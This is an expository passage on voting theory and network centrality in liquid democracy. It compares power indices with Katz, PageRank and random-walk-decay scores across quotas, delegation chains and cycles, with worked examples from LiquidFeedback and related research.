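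*A Three-Dimensional Voting System in Hong Kong* (2014) cites results by Josep Freixas showing that the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik rankings coincide in a class of games called weakly complete, which includes this one, but that the Johnston index, which weights swings differently, can give another ranking. For each winning group that at least one member could bring down by leaving, the Johnston index divides the credit equally among all such members. For this network it gives A and a4 about 0.251 each, B 0.150, a3 0.146, a2 0.057, b1 and b2 0.055 each, and a1 0.036. B now ranks just above a3 because B's swings more often come in groups with few other indispensable members, and a2 now ranks just above b1 and b2. These differences are tiny, and A and a4 still rank highest.

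### Changing the damping factor

B's score is 1 + 2α and A's is 1 + α + α² + α³ + α⁴. A is ahead when α + α² + α³ + α⁴ is greater than 2α. Subtracting α from both sides and dividing by α turns this into

$$\alpha + \alpha^2 + \alpha^3 > 1$$

which holds once α exceeds about 0.544. If α is the share of issues on which members rely on their delegates, A overtakes B when members with a delegate vote directly on less than about 46% of issues. At α = 0.5 or below, lengthening A's chain would never be enough, because the limit on what a chain can add, α/(1 − α), is then no more than the 2α that B gets from two direct delegators.

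Voter a4, like the end of the four-voter chain earlier, overtakes a person with two direct delegators only when α passes about 0.618.

| α | A | a4 | a3 | a2 | B | Order of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.425 | 1.417 | 1.39 | 1.3 | 1.6 | B, A, a4 |
| 0.5 | 1.938 | 1.875 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 2 | B, A, a4 |
| 0.6 | 2.306 | 2.176 | 1.96 | 1.6 | 2.2 | A, B, a4 |
| 0.9 | 4.095 | 3.439 | 2.71 | 1.9 | 2.8 | A, a4, B |

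The other three voters score 1 at every α. When α is above 0.618, Katz centrality no longer puts any pair of voters in the opposite order from the delegative indices at a quota of five, although the ties still differ. As α approaches 1, the scores approach nominal weight and B's lead over a3 shrinks to zero.

*Liquid FM* (2015), which uses viscous democracy to recommend music, describes all users as becoming equal as α approaches 0. Their scores do converge, but B still ranks above A. At α = 0.01, B scores 1.02 and A about 1.0101. Benzi and Klymko (2013), in *On the limiting behavior of parameter-dependent network centrality measures*, proved that the Katz ranking becomes a ranking by the number of direct incoming links as α approaches 0. Their theorem is for networks in which everyone can reach everyone else, which isn't the case here, but the formulas for A and B give the same result because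 B has two direct delegators and A has one.

Changes of leader like this also occur outside delegation networks. Rehm, Matar and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of the Katz parameter on node ranking*, construct a small network in which each of three nodes ranks first for some range of α. They also rank 99 medical conditions in a NASA model of space-mission risk by the working time a crew would lose as one condition led to others. Lowering α from 1 to 0.4 moves one condition from ninth place to outside the top ten, although the first two places don't change. They conclude that no value of α is best everywhere, and that on a mission the choice should depend on how many steps of progression are realistic in the time available.

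Rehm and colleagues also treat two nodes as unranked when their scores fall within a margin of error. This seems sensible for A and B at α = 0.5. With a margin of 0.1, the measure could not rank A against B or a4, though it could still rank B above a4. A platform that published "B is the most influential member" because of a 0.0625 lead would be relying too heavily on its estimate of α.

### Changing the quota

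A majority quota for eight votes can be five, six, seven or eight. The table gives each voter's delegative Banzhaf measure in 128ths.

| Voter | Quota 5 | Quota 6 | Quota 7 | Quota 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a4 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| a3 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 14 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| a2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| b1, b2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| a1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Raising the quota by one vote, to six, brings B level with A. The whole chain has only five votes, so nothing passes without B. Voter a3 also becomes indispensable, because A, a4 and all of B's side have only five votes together. At a quota of seven, a2 joins A, B and a3 at the top of the ranking. At eight, every voter must agree, so each has a Banzhaf measure of 1/128 and a Shapley-Shubik value of 1/8.

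The endpoint game changes more abruptly. At a quota of five, A has a Banzhaf measure of 1 and B has 0, but at a quota of six, seven or eight, both have 1/2.

Some voters' scores also rise and fall as the quota changes. *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights* (2016) reports that in weighted voting a very small change in the quota can cause sharp fluctuations. Something similar happens to a1, even though this game isn't weighted. Voter a1's Shapley-Shubik value is 0.033 at a quota of five, 0.006 at six, 0.036 at seven and 0.125 at eight. The value dips at six because a1 is then decisive only if B's side supplies exactly one vote, and only one combination does that, B without b1 or b2. At seven, B's side has to supply two votes, which it can do in two ways.

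Voter a1 ranks below b1 at quotas of five and six but ties with b1 at seven and eight. Voter a2 ties with b1 and b2 at five but ranks above them at six and seven. The Shapley-Shubik value gives the same order as the Banzhaf measure at all four quotas.

B can tie A on either delegative index but cannot rank above it under any majority quota. The quota can change the ranking only under the power indices, and α can change it only under Katz centrality.

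## Whether influence should depend on the quota

When the quota in the eight-voter network rose from five votes to six, B's power indices became equal to A's, but their Katz scores did not change. The network scores leave out something important if the votes only count in a ballot with a known quota. But if members also use their votes in discussions, or under several different rules, no single quota describes their influence.

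### Gains in votes that bring no power

*Approximating power by weights* (Kurz, 2018) describes a company with three large shareholders, who own 35%, 34% and 17%, and many small ones, who share the other 14%. In a simple majority vote, the three large shareholders are equally powerful, like the members of Napel's council, because any two of them can win. The small shareholders have no power, because together with one large shareholder they reach 49% at most.

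If the small holders all delegate to the largest one, its share rises from 35% to 49%, but its Banzhaf measure stays at 1/2 because it still needs one of the other two to win a vote. If another 2% then moves to it from the 17% holder, it has 51% and decides every vote alone, so its measure rises to 1. A network score would have risen by the same amount for each of these 16 points.

Changing the quota can also shift power without any votes moving. If the same company required two thirds, the 35% and 34% holders could still pass a proposal together. The 17% holder, who had as much power as either of them under majority rule, would have none, because 35%, 17% and 14% add up to only 66%. Zick et al. show in *The Shapley Value as a Function of the Quota* that it is easy to compute the quota that gives a chosen player the highest Shapley-Shubik index, so whoever writes the rules could favour someone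 in a way that network scores would not reveal.

### One network and many rules

In the model of Grossi and colleagues, one delegation graph serves many issues, which can have different quotas. An organisation might decide its budget by simple majority but require a two-thirds majority to change its statutes. A single power score per member would necessarily fit one rule better than the other.

LiquidFeedback also has thresholds before the final ballot. *A Finite Discourse Space for an Infinite Number of Participants* describes four phases, with example lengths of four weeks for admission, eight for discussion, four for verification and four for voting. To leave the admission phase, an issue needs at least one proposal with enough supporters. Each proposal must then meet another supporter quorum before the voting phase.

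The admission threshold changes with the platform's workload. According to *LiquidFeedback's Issue Limiter*, the number of supporters an issue needs is

$$S = B \cdot f^{\,n/N - 1}$$

where *n* is the number of open issues, adjusted for how long each one runs, *N* is a reference number of issues, *B* is the number of supporters needed when *n* equals *N*, and *f* sets how steeply the requirement grows. Suppose *B* is 50, *N* is 10 and *f* is 2. An issue then needs 50 supporters when ten issues are open, about 71 when fifteen are open and 100 when twenty are open. A delegate with 60 votes can admit an issue alone in the first case but needs 40 more supporters in the last.

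The admission phase is a reason to calculate power under several quotas rather than to give up on quotas, because an admission quorum is itself a threshold, and some members will be swing voters for it. The quorum will usually be far below half the votes, so two opposing groups can each admit a proposal. Napel notes that parliaments have similar rules for setting up an inquiry. Zhang and Grossi's delegative game excludes quotas this low, but the Banzhaf formula still works for such quotas.

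Discussion gives a better argument for measuring influence without a quota, because delegated votes also count there and no fixed total makes a suggestion succeed. Nobody is a swing voter, so a power index has nothing to count. Even the final vote fits the indices imperfectly, because members can rank competing proposals as well as vote yes or no, according to LiquidFeedback's *How does it work?*.

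### What a random quota does to power

A voting theorist can deal with an unknown quota by averaging power over all possible quotas. If every quota between 0% and 100% of the votes is equally likely, a voter's average Banzhaf measure is exactly their share of the votes.

If a group of the other voters holds a share *x* of the votes, a voter with share *w* can swing it only if the quota is above *x* and no higher than *x* + *w*. That range has length *w*, so the quota falls within it with probability *w*, whichever group it is. The Shapley-Shubik index gives the same result because it also averages over groups, only with different weights.

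The result still holds if the quota must be more than half. If a voter can swing a group at a quota of 40%, that voter can swing the group of everybody else at 60%, so low and high quotas contribute equally. Napel credits the Banzhaf version to Dubey and Shapley. Zick's *On Random Quotas and Proportional Representation in Weighted Voting Games* shows that for some kinds of weights, many individual quotas also give Shapley-Shubik indices close to the voters' shares.

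So the number of votes a person holds also has a meaning in voting theory, because it is proportional to their average power when the quota is unknown. But most organisations know their quota. The 17% shareholder has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2 under majority rule and 0 under a two-thirds rule. The average over all quotas, 0.17, is of little use to a shareholder who knows that the company always votes by simple majority.

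### When power follows weight

Even with a known quota, the dispute matters much less in a large assembly where no voter dominates. In 1952 Penrose suggested that if the quota is half the total weight, the ratio between two voters' power approaches the ratio between their weights as the number of voters grows. Lindner (2008) points out in *A Special Case of Penrose's Limit Theorem When Abstention Is Allowed* that Penrose gave no rigorous proof and that there are counterexamples.

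Napel describes an assembly in which one voter has one vote, everyone else has two, and a proposal needs a majority. With four voters there are seven votes, so a proposal passes exactly when at least two of the larger voters support it, and the one-vote member has no power. With five voters there are nine votes, any three voters can win, and the one-vote member is as powerful as the others. As voters are added, the ratio of the small voter's power to a larger voter's alternates between 0 and 1. It never settles at 1/2, the ratio of their votes, even though everyone's share of the votes shrinks towards zero.

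Later theorems add the conditions that rule this out:

- **Banzhaf measure:** Ines Lindner and Moshé Machover proved in 2004 that Penrose's claim holds at a quota of one half under stricter conditions. In the version that Lindner proved in 2008, the weights take only a limited number of whole-number values, and the values that keep recurring as the assembly grows have no common divisor greater than 1. In Napel's example, the only recurring value is 2.
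- **Shapley-Shubik index:** Abraham Neyman proved in 1982 that the indices approach the voters' shares of the weight if the largest share shrinks towards zero and the quota is not too close to 0% or 100%.

Most delegation platforms meet the divisor condition easily, because many members carry only their own vote. The condition that nobody dominates is harder to meet.

The quota of one half matters for the Banzhaf measure. *Ready for the design of voting rules?* (2014) sets out the conjecture that the same result holds for any quota, but a direct count shows that it fails. Suppose ten voters have one vote each, ten have two, and a proposal needs 27 of the 30 votes. A two-vote member can swing 264 groups and a one-vote member 174, a ratio of about 1.52. With 40 voters and the same 90% quota, the ratio is about 1.48, and it moves towards 1.45 as the assembly grows. The table gives the ratio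 that very large assemblies approach when half the members have one vote and half have two.

| Quota | Power of a two-vote member divided by power of a one-vote member (Banzhaf) |
|---|---|
| One half | 2 |
| Two thirds | 1.92 |
| Three quarters | 1.81 |
| 90% | 1.45 |
| Unanimity | 1 |

With a two-thirds rule the error is about 4%, so a ranking by votes would still be a good guide. Near unanimity, almost every voter is indispensable and extra votes add little influence. The Shapley-Shubik ratio, by contrast, approaches 2 at every fixed quota below unanimity.

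Real assemblies can get close to these limits with few voters. Lindner treats the American Electoral College as 51 blocs with 538 votes and a quota of 270. California has 10.2% of the votes, a Shapley-Shubik index of 11.0% and a Banzhaf index of 11.4%. Alaska has 0.56% of the votes and indices of 0.54% and 0.55% respectively. Lindner finds that power starts to follow weight at around 15 voters if the weights aren't too unequal, and that convergence is slower when the quota is high. Lindner's theorem also allows for abstention if all voters are equally likely to abstain, which makes it more useful for organisations with low turnout.

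Proportional power still leaves a difference that votes alone don't show. When the quota is one half, a voter's Banzhaf measure is approximately

$$B_i \approx w_i \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \sum_{j \neq i} w_j^2}}$$

so it depends on how concentrated everybody else's votes are. In an assembly of 10,000 direct voters, each has about a 0.8% chance of being decisive. If nearly all of them delegate to a hundred people, who end up with about a hundred votes each, someone who still votes alone has a chance of about 0.08%. That person has one vote in both cases, and so has an expected voting weight of 1 in both, but is only a tenth as likely to decide the result.

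### A large delegate among many small voters

The limit theorems fail for assemblies with super-voters because the largest share doesn't shrink as the assembly grows. Napel's simplest example is a voter who always has 51% of the votes, while the other 49% is divided among more and more people. Under majority rule, the large voter decides everything, however many small voters there are.

Kurz works with error bounds that have the form

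$$\text{total error} \le c \cdot \frac{\text{largest share}}{\min(q,\, 1 - q)}$$

where the total error adds up the differences between each voter's share of the power and share of the votes, *q* is the quota as a share of all votes, and *c* depends on the index. Apart from the constant, Kurz concludes, this is the best kind of bound available. The bound grows in proportion to the largest share, and a 90% quota allows five times as much error as a quota of one half.

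Suppose a delegate holds 42% of the votes, the largest delegate's share of delegated votes in the median DAO, and a great many tiny voters share the other 58%. Napel explains how to simplify the Banzhaf calculation for this case. If each small voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, about half of their weight, or 29% of all votes, will support any proposal. Proposals therefore get about 71% with the delegate's support and 29% without it.

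The Shapley-Shubik index places voters in a random order, and the delegate is equally likely to arrive at any point in it. Under majority rule, the delegate is pivotal if the small voters who arrived earlier have between 8% and 50% of all votes, which happens in about 72% of the orderings.

| Quota | Delegate's share of the votes | Banzhaf measure | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over one half | 0.42 | close to 1 | 0.72 |
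| Two thirds | 0.42 | close to 1 | 0.57 |
| Three quarters | 0.42 | close to 0 | 0.43 |

When the quota is three quarters, almost nothing passes even with the delegate's support, so the delegate's Banzhaf measure falls sharply. Whether this delegate controls the organisation therefore depends on the quota.

The choice of measure also depends on how the small voters behave. Suppose a delegate has 10% of the votes and a thousand small voters share the rest. If the small voters vote independently and are equally likely to vote for or against, their votes in favour of any proposal will make up about 45% of the total, and the delegate's 10% will decide almost every majority vote. The Banzhaf measure is therefore close to 1. The Shapley-Shubik index is only 0.11, because it assumes that small voters tend to lean the same way and so often decide the vote without the delegate. For this delegate,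 the choice between the two power indices makes far more difference than the choice between the Shapley-Shubik index and a simple count of votes.

Averages over many possible assemblies can hide such cases. *Voting Power and Proportional Representation* reports that when party sizes are random and there are many parties, the average ratio of power to weight is close to 1. That is reassuring for someone designing a parliament before an election, but it is a poor guide to power in an organisation where one delegate already holds 42% of the votes.

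### Average votes and average power

When delegations change from issue to issue, calculating power from the average number of votes each person carries gives the wrong answer.

Suppose three voters have one vote each and a proposal needs two votes to pass. Voter 3 delegates to voter 1 on 20% of issues and votes directly on the rest. When voter 3 votes directly, all three have a Banzhaf measure of 1/2 in the endpoint game. When voter 3 delegates, voter 1 has two votes and decides alone, so the measures are 1, 0 and 0. Averaged over all issues, voter 1's power is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and the other two have 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 each.

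Voters 1, 2 and 3 cast an average of 1.2, 1 and 0.8 votes. With three whole votes, "at least two votes" and "more than half the votes" are the same rule, but they differ when the weights are fractions. Voters 2 and 3 together have 1.8 votes, which is more than half but less than two.

| Calculation | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power on each issue, then averaged | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
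| Average votes cast (1.2, 1, 0.8), more than half needed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average votes cast (1.2, 1, 0.8), two needed | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected voting weights (1.2, 1, 1), two needed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three shortcuts give wrong figures. Two hide voter 1's advantage and the third exaggerates it. Voter 1 casts either one vote or two, and the second matters because it is enough to win. The average of 1.2 votes spreads this extra vote over all issues, so it misses the cases in which the extra vote takes voter 1 past the quota. Expected voting weight is therefore not the same as expected power, and it is a mistake to put it into a power index as though it were a fixed number of votes.

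Colley and colleagues correctly calculate power for each possible set of weights before averaging. Their measure gives the three voters in this example scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. Voter 3's score is what voter 3 could achieve by always voting directly. Voter 3 does so on 80% of issues, and multiplying the score by that share gives 0.4. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019) and *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights* also calculate power before averaging.

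If every quota from zero to three votes is equally likely, a voter's power always equals their share of the votes. Averaging the votes and averaging the power then both give 0.4 for voter 1, 0.33 for voter 2 and 0.27 for voter 3. The two calculations differ when the quota is fixed.

### Choosing a measure for a given use

Determining whether a delegate can force through next month's statute change requires the quota for that vote and an estimate of who will vote directly. Expected voting weight isn't enough, even if it ranks the delegates correctly. A moderator who wants to know whose suggestions have the most support in a discussion can use expected voting weight, since no quota applies.

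Whether influence should depend on the quota is hard to decide when a platform shows one general ranking to all its members. The platform could use its own records to decide. For each kind of decision, it can take the current delegations, simulate many issues using members' recorded rates of direct voting, and count how often each person could change the result under the rule that applies. It can then compare the resulting ranking with the ranking by expected voting weight. If the two agree on the members near the top, the quota adds little and the platform can use expected voting weight, which is simpler. If a delegate ranks much higher under one rule than under another, a single ranking would mislead members, and the platform should show that person's chance of deciding the vote separately for each rule.

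## How distance, choice of delegate and cycles affect each ranking

Even with a fixed quota, a single change to the delegations can raise a person's network score and lower their power index. The smallest example has three voters.

### An extra delegation that costs a delegate power

Three voters have one vote each, and a proposal needs two votes to pass. Voter 2 delegates to voter 1, and voter 3 votes alone. Then voter 3 delegates to voter 2.

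```
Before   2 ──> 1     3

After    3 ──> 2 ──> 1
```

D'Angelo and colleagues use this example to prove that a voter can lose power in the delegative game by gaining an indirect delegation. The table shows how many votes count for each group of supporters.

| Group | Votes that count before | Votes that count after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 (wins) | 2 (wins) |
| 1 and 3 | 2 (wins) | 1 (loses) |
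| 2 and 3 | 1 (loses) | 0 (loses) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 (wins) | 3 (wins) |

No voter can win alone. Before the change, voter 1 can swing three of the four groups the other two can form: voter 2 alone, voter 3 alone, and both together. Afterwards, voter 1 can no longer swing voter 3 alone.

| Voter | Delegative Banzhaf measure | Delegative Shapley-Shubik value | Katz centrality (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
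| 1 | 3/4 → 1/2 | 2/3 → 1/2 | 1.5 → 1.75 |
| 2 | 1/4 → 1/2 | 1/6 → 1/2 | 1 → 1.5 |
| 3 | 1/4 → 0 | 1/6 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

Voter 1 used to need either voter 2 or voter 3 to win. Now voter 3's vote counts only when voter 2 is present, and voters 1 and 2 can win without it. Voter 1 therefore depends on voter 2, the intermediary, who is now just as powerful as voter 1.

Voter 1's influence falls even without the delegative game's rule that a vote needs its whole path, although more people now delegate to voter 1, directly or through others. Suppose, as on LiquidFeedback, that anyone with a delegate may still vote directly. Suppose also that they delegate half the time and that every direct vote is equally likely to be for or against. After the same change, the probability that voter 1 could change the result, which is the measure Colley and colleagues propose, falls from 0.75 to 0.625.

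Voter 3's new delegation to voter 2 reduces voter 1's influence. Voter 3's vote reaches voter 1 only when voter 2 also delegates, and voter 1 then already has the two votes needed to pass or block the proposal. When voter 2 votes directly, voter 3's vote may go to voter 2, who can then decide the outcome alone. If each voter who has a delegate uses that delegate with probability *p*, voter 1 loses *p*(1 − *p*)/2, which is positive for every *p* between 0 and 1.

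The fall in power is therefore probably due to this small assembly and not to a quirk of one formula. The rise in Katz centrality is also correct, because voter 1 does cast more votes on average, but the third vote is never needed.

The same change can help a delegate in a larger assembly. Suppose again that voter 2 delegates to voter 1, everyone else votes alone, and voter 3 then delegates to voter 2.

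| Voters | Quota | Voter 1's delegative Banzhaf measure before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.469 | 0.5 |

With seven voters, four of the people who vote alone could originally pass a proposal without voter 1. Once voter 3's vote depends on voter 1, some of these groups of four also need voter 1. This gain outweighs the loss from depending on voter 2. Voter 1's Katz centrality rises from 1.5 to 1.75 in all three assemblies, because it depends only on the voters in the chain.

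### Changes that never lower a delegate's score

If voter 3 had delegated directly to voter 1, voter 1's Banzhaf measure would have stayed at 3/4 and their Katz score would have risen to 2. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that a new direct delegation never lowers the recipient's delegative Banzhaf measure or Shapley-Shubik value, provided it doesn't create a cycle.

The proof takes any group that the recipient could already swing:

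- **With the recipient,** the group contains the recipient's whole path to an endpoint. The new delegator's vote now travels along that path, so it still counts if it counted before, and the group still wins.
- **Without the recipient,** the new delegation can only take votes away from the group, so the group still loses.

Every old swing therefore remains a swing. The first step fails for an indirect delegation, because a group may include the recipient and the new delegator but not the person between them, as with the group of voters 1 and 3.

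In network centrality measures, a new direct delegation adds α times the delegator's score to the delegate's score. An indirect delegation adds less but never lowers the score. Centrality measures and power indices therefore agree about direct delegations but differ on indirect ones.

They also agree that removing an intermediary doesn't lower the measured influence of the people further along the chain. D'Angelo and colleagues prove this for the power indices. For example, suppose voter 1 in the four-voter chain skips voter 2 and delegates to voter 3, with the quota still at three.

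| Voter | Delegative Banzhaf measure | Katz centrality (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 1/8 | 1 → 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 → 1/8 | 1.5 → 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 → 3/8 | 1.75 → 2 |
| 4 | 1/4 → 3/8 | 1.875 → 2 |

Voters 3 and 4 gain on both measures, and voter 2 loses on both. The measures give different results only for voter 1, who made the change.

### What happens when an intermediary breaks the path

Both approaches discount long chains because somebody in the middle may break them, but they have different events in mind.

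In the delegative game, a path breaks when an intermediary is missing from the group that supports a proposal, and the votes delegated through that person are not counted. On LiquidFeedback, the path stays intact if an intermediary does nothing. An intermediary who votes breaks the path and casts every vote that had reached them.

The delegative game therefore leaves out what an active intermediary can do with delegated votes. On LiquidFeedback, for example, voter 3 in the four-voter chain can pass a proposal alone. The game also gives inactive intermediaries a veto over those votes, which they don't have on LiquidFeedback.

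In the three-voter chain, for example, suppose voters 1 and 3 favour a proposal, while voter 2 dislikes it but doesn't vote. In the game, voter 3's vote can't reach voter 1 through voter 2, so the proposal fails. On LiquidFeedback, all three votes reach voter 1, so the proposal passes.

The two rules also differ in whether they can account for an issue's importance. Behrens and colleagues point out that when participation is higher, as in important decisions, more chains break up and the remaining ones are shorter. Expected voting weight can reflect this through a lower α, which favours people with direct delegators. The delegative Banzhaf measure has no such parameter. It counts every group equally, so an intermediary is present in half of them regardless of the issue's importance.

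### Whether a person's own delegation should count

Voter 1 in the four-voter chain has a delegative Banzhaf measure of 0 when delegating to voter 2. Delegating to voter 3 or 4 instead, or voting alone, would raise it to 1/8. Random walk decay gives voter 1 a score of 1 in every case, because the score depends only on who delegates to a person.

Grossi and colleagues call this independence "lack of self-impact" and connect it with strategyproofness, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting what they want. This condition suits a platform with suspendible delegations, where voting switches off a person's own delegation.

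In Zhang and Grossi's game, a delegator can act only through the delegate, so the choice of delegate matters and delegating never raises the delegator's power. In the three-voter example, voter 3's power falls from 1/4 to 0 because voters 1 and 2 can now win without voter 3 whenever voter 3's vote can count.

This difference depends on whether a measure lets the delegator keep the right to vote, not on whether it comes from voting theory or network science. Colley and colleagues' measure is a power index, with a quota and winning groups, but a person's own delegation does not affect their score because the calculation has that person vote directly. In the three-voter example, at even odds of delegating, voter 3 scores 0.25 both before and after delegating to voter 2.

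The delegative game is the better model for a one-off election in which delegating means giving up the ballot. Random walk decay and Colley and colleagues' measure are better where people can step in at any time, though each describes only what a person could do by stepping in. If someone votes on 5% of issues and relies on a delegate for the rest, neither measure distinguishes a delegate who nearly always votes as that person would have from one who never votes.

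### A chain that closes into a cycle

Voter 4, at the end of the four-voter chain, can turn it into a cycle by delegating to voter 1 while the other voters' delegations stay the same. The table gives voter 4's scores with a quota of three and with α and the probability of delegating both at 0.9.

| Measure | Voter 4 at the end of the chain | Voter 4 in the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Delegative Banzhaf measure | 0.25 | 0 |
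| Colley and colleagues' measure | 0.862 | 0.862 |
| Random walk decay | 3.439 | 3.439 |
| PageRank and Katz centrality | 3.439 | 10 |

One delegation reduces voter 4's power to zero under the first measure, does not change it under the next two, and nearly triples it under the last.

When delegations form a cycle, the delegative Banzhaf measure falls to zero because the network no longer has an endpoint. This amounts to counting the cycle as an abstention, which is reasonable only if delegators can't vote. D'Angelo and colleagues exclude cycles from their model.

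Colley and colleagues also count an unbroken cycle as an abstention, but their measure gives voter 4 full credit for being able to break it. If voter 4 votes directly, the cycle becomes a chain again with voter 4 at the end, so the two scores are equal.

PageRank goes wrong in the other direction. Everyone in a cycle without outside delegators has one delegator with the same score as their own, so if that score is *x*, the one-step rule gives

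$$x = 1 + \alpha x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

The length of a cycle doesn't affect its members' PageRank. When α is 0.9, each member scores 10 whether the cycle has two people or two hundred. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (2020) proves that PageRank counts every visit by the random walker, so a vote in a cycle counts again each time it returns to the same person.

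A score of 10 can't be a number of votes when only four people have one each. Random walk decay stops counting after one lap, which gives

$$RWD = 1 + \alpha + \cdots + \alpha^{n-1} = \frac{1-\alpha^n}{1-\alpha}$$

for a cycle of *n* people. With four members and α = 0.9, this is 3.439. It is easy to check against the votes themselves. When one member votes, that member casts all four votes on 72.9% of issues, three on 8.1%, two on 9% and only their own on 10%, and the average is 3.439.

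### Stars against cycles

Grossi and colleagues argue against PageRank because it fails two requirements that random walk decay meets. The first is that the centre of a star should score at least as high as a member of a cycle of the same size, because direct support should count for more than indirect support. The second is that members of a larger cycle should score higher than members of a smaller one.

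| People in the group | Centre of a star | Member of a cycle, random walk decay | Member of a cycle, PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.439 | 10 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 6.513 | 10 |
| 20 | 18.1 | 8.784 | 10 |

These scores again use α = 0.9. PageRank puts the cycle ahead of the star only when

$$\alpha > \frac{n-2}{n-1}$$

which is 2/3 for four people and about 0.95 for twenty. At α = 0.5 it ranks the four-voter star first, by 2.5 to 2. A platform whose members often vote in person might therefore never see the star and the cycle in the wrong order. The objection about size applies at every α, and it seems to me the more damaging of the two.

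A defender of PageRank can reply that it satisfies a natural condition of its own. Wąs and colleagues showed that random walk decay and PageRank share all their axioms but one, with PageRank satisfying "edge swap" in place of lack of self-impact. Edge swap requires that if two people with equal scores and the same number of outgoing arrows exchange the targets of one arrow each, nobody's score changes.

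Edge swap is plausible on the web, since a link from one page is worth as much as a link from an equally important page, but it has an odd consequence among voters. Suppose 1 delegates to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 1, and then voters 1 and 3 exchange delegates. Voters 1 and 4 now delegate to each other, as do voters 2 and 3. Each voter could receive three other votes before the exchange and can now receive only one. Random walk decay falls from 3.439 to 1.9 for each voter, while PageRank stays at 10, as edge swap requires.

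### Whether cycles waste votes

If voting directly suspends a member's delegation, a cycle's votes go unused only when none of its members vote. For this reason, Behrens (2015), in *Circular Delegations*, called cycles a "nonexistent problem" in LiquidFeedback. *Votiverse* (2026), the design for another governance platform, has the same rule.

Closing a chain into a cycle increases the average number of votes cast if the person at the end is no more likely to vote than anyone else. Suppose each of the four voters votes directly on half of all issues. In the chain, voter 4's vote is lost whenever voter 4 doesn't vote, and an average of 3.06 votes are cast. In the cycle, three other people can cast each vote if its owner doesn't, and the average is 3.75. If each person votes directly on only 10% of issues, the averages are 0.90 and 1.38.

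Behrens and colleagues call a cycle a "compound endpoint" because any member can cast all the votes that reach the cycle, including those from outside. Suppose Nora and Paul delegate to each other, three other people delegate to Nora, and one delegates to Paul. If only Nora votes, she casts all six votes. If Paul also votes, he takes back his own vote and his supporter's, leaving Nora with four.

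Grossi and Nitsche describe a way to divide a cycle's weight among its members by letting the votes move along the arrows until the distribution settles. In their example, nine votes flow into a cycle of three people, who end up with three each. This is fairer to the cycle's members than a score of zero, but everyone outside the cycle gets nothing, as delegators do in the endpoint game. The split is equal only if the members vote directly equally often. Otherwise, those who vote directly more often get more of the weight.

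### Why people form cycles on purpose

Behrens and colleagues, who developed LiquidFeedback, report from their own observation, without figures, that some active participants deliberately create cycles as a fallback. Brill and colleagues offer a theory of why sensible people would do this.

In this model, each voter has a position on a line from 0 to 1, which might represent political opinion, and a fixed probability of voting on any issue. Each voter names one default delegate, who matters only when the voter doesn't vote. Voters want whoever finally casts their vote to be close to them. The value to a voter is their tolerance (the greatest distance they will accept) minus the actual distance, or zero if nobody casts the vote.

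Suppose A and B are 0.1 apart, both have a tolerance of 0.25, and each votes on 30% of issues. Without a delegation, A's expected value is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. If A delegates to B, A also gains on issues where B votes and A doesn't. This adds 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.25 − 0.1) = 0.0315, for a total of 0.1065. The same calculation applies to B, so each delegates to the other. Neither loses anything by delegating, because a delegation has no effect when the voter who made it votes.

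Brill and colleagues prove a general version of this for stable outcomes, in which nobody can do better by changing their own delegate. If acceptance is always mutual and nobody is certain to vote or certain to stay away, every connected group of two or more people in a stable outcome contains exactly one cycle.

An endpoint of a chain who has a direct delegator can always delegate back to that person, which creates a cycle. If the endpoint then stays away and the delegator votes, the endpoint's vote goes to someone acceptable. Otherwise nothing changes, so every endpoint with a delegator has a reason to delegate. The same group can't contain a second cycle, because each person has only one outgoing delegation.

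In Zhang and Grossi's model, by contrast, the most accurate voter never delegates back to a follower, because the resulting cycle would reduce that voter's power to zero. The two models lead to opposite advice because only Brill and colleagues let a delegator vote.

Both conditions in the theorem matter. If A accepts B but B doesn't accept A, then A delegates to B and B delegates to nobody. Someone who votes on every issue also has no use for a delegate. A stable outcome may not exist. Brill and colleagues found one counterexample with three voters and another with four voters who all have the same tolerance. But in 20,000 simulated cases with mutual acceptance, letting voters revise their choices one at a time always led to a stable outcome. When they dropped the mutual-acceptance condition, nearly every connected group still contained a cycle. Cycles had about 4.9 members on average, and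 the members' positions were close together.

An example from Brill and colleagues suggests that a cycle can harm people outside it. Grossi and Nitsche's conclusion that cycles are "beneficial at most" does hold for the number of votes cast. The example has three voters at positions 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88, each with a tolerance of 0.4. The middle voter votes on 90% of issues and the other two on 10%. The group does best overall if both outer voters delegate to the middle one, who delegates to nobody.

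However, the middle voter does slightly better by delegating to one of the outer voters, say the one at 0.12. On the rare issues where only the voter at 0.12 votes, the vote of the voter at 0.88 now goes to someone 0.76 away. That is nearly twice the distance the voter at 0.88 would accept, and they would rather their vote went unused. Their loss is about sixteen times the middle voter's gain. The voter at 0.12 gains expected voting weight, because they can now receive two more votes.

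The argument that cycles are harmless also depends on each person having a single delegate. Behrens warns that cycles become a problem again if members can list several delegates in order of preference. Any such system that respects people's choices must either treat delegators and direct voters unequally or allow "negative voting weight", where supporting a proposal can reduce its chance of passing.

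## Split delegations and unequal stakes

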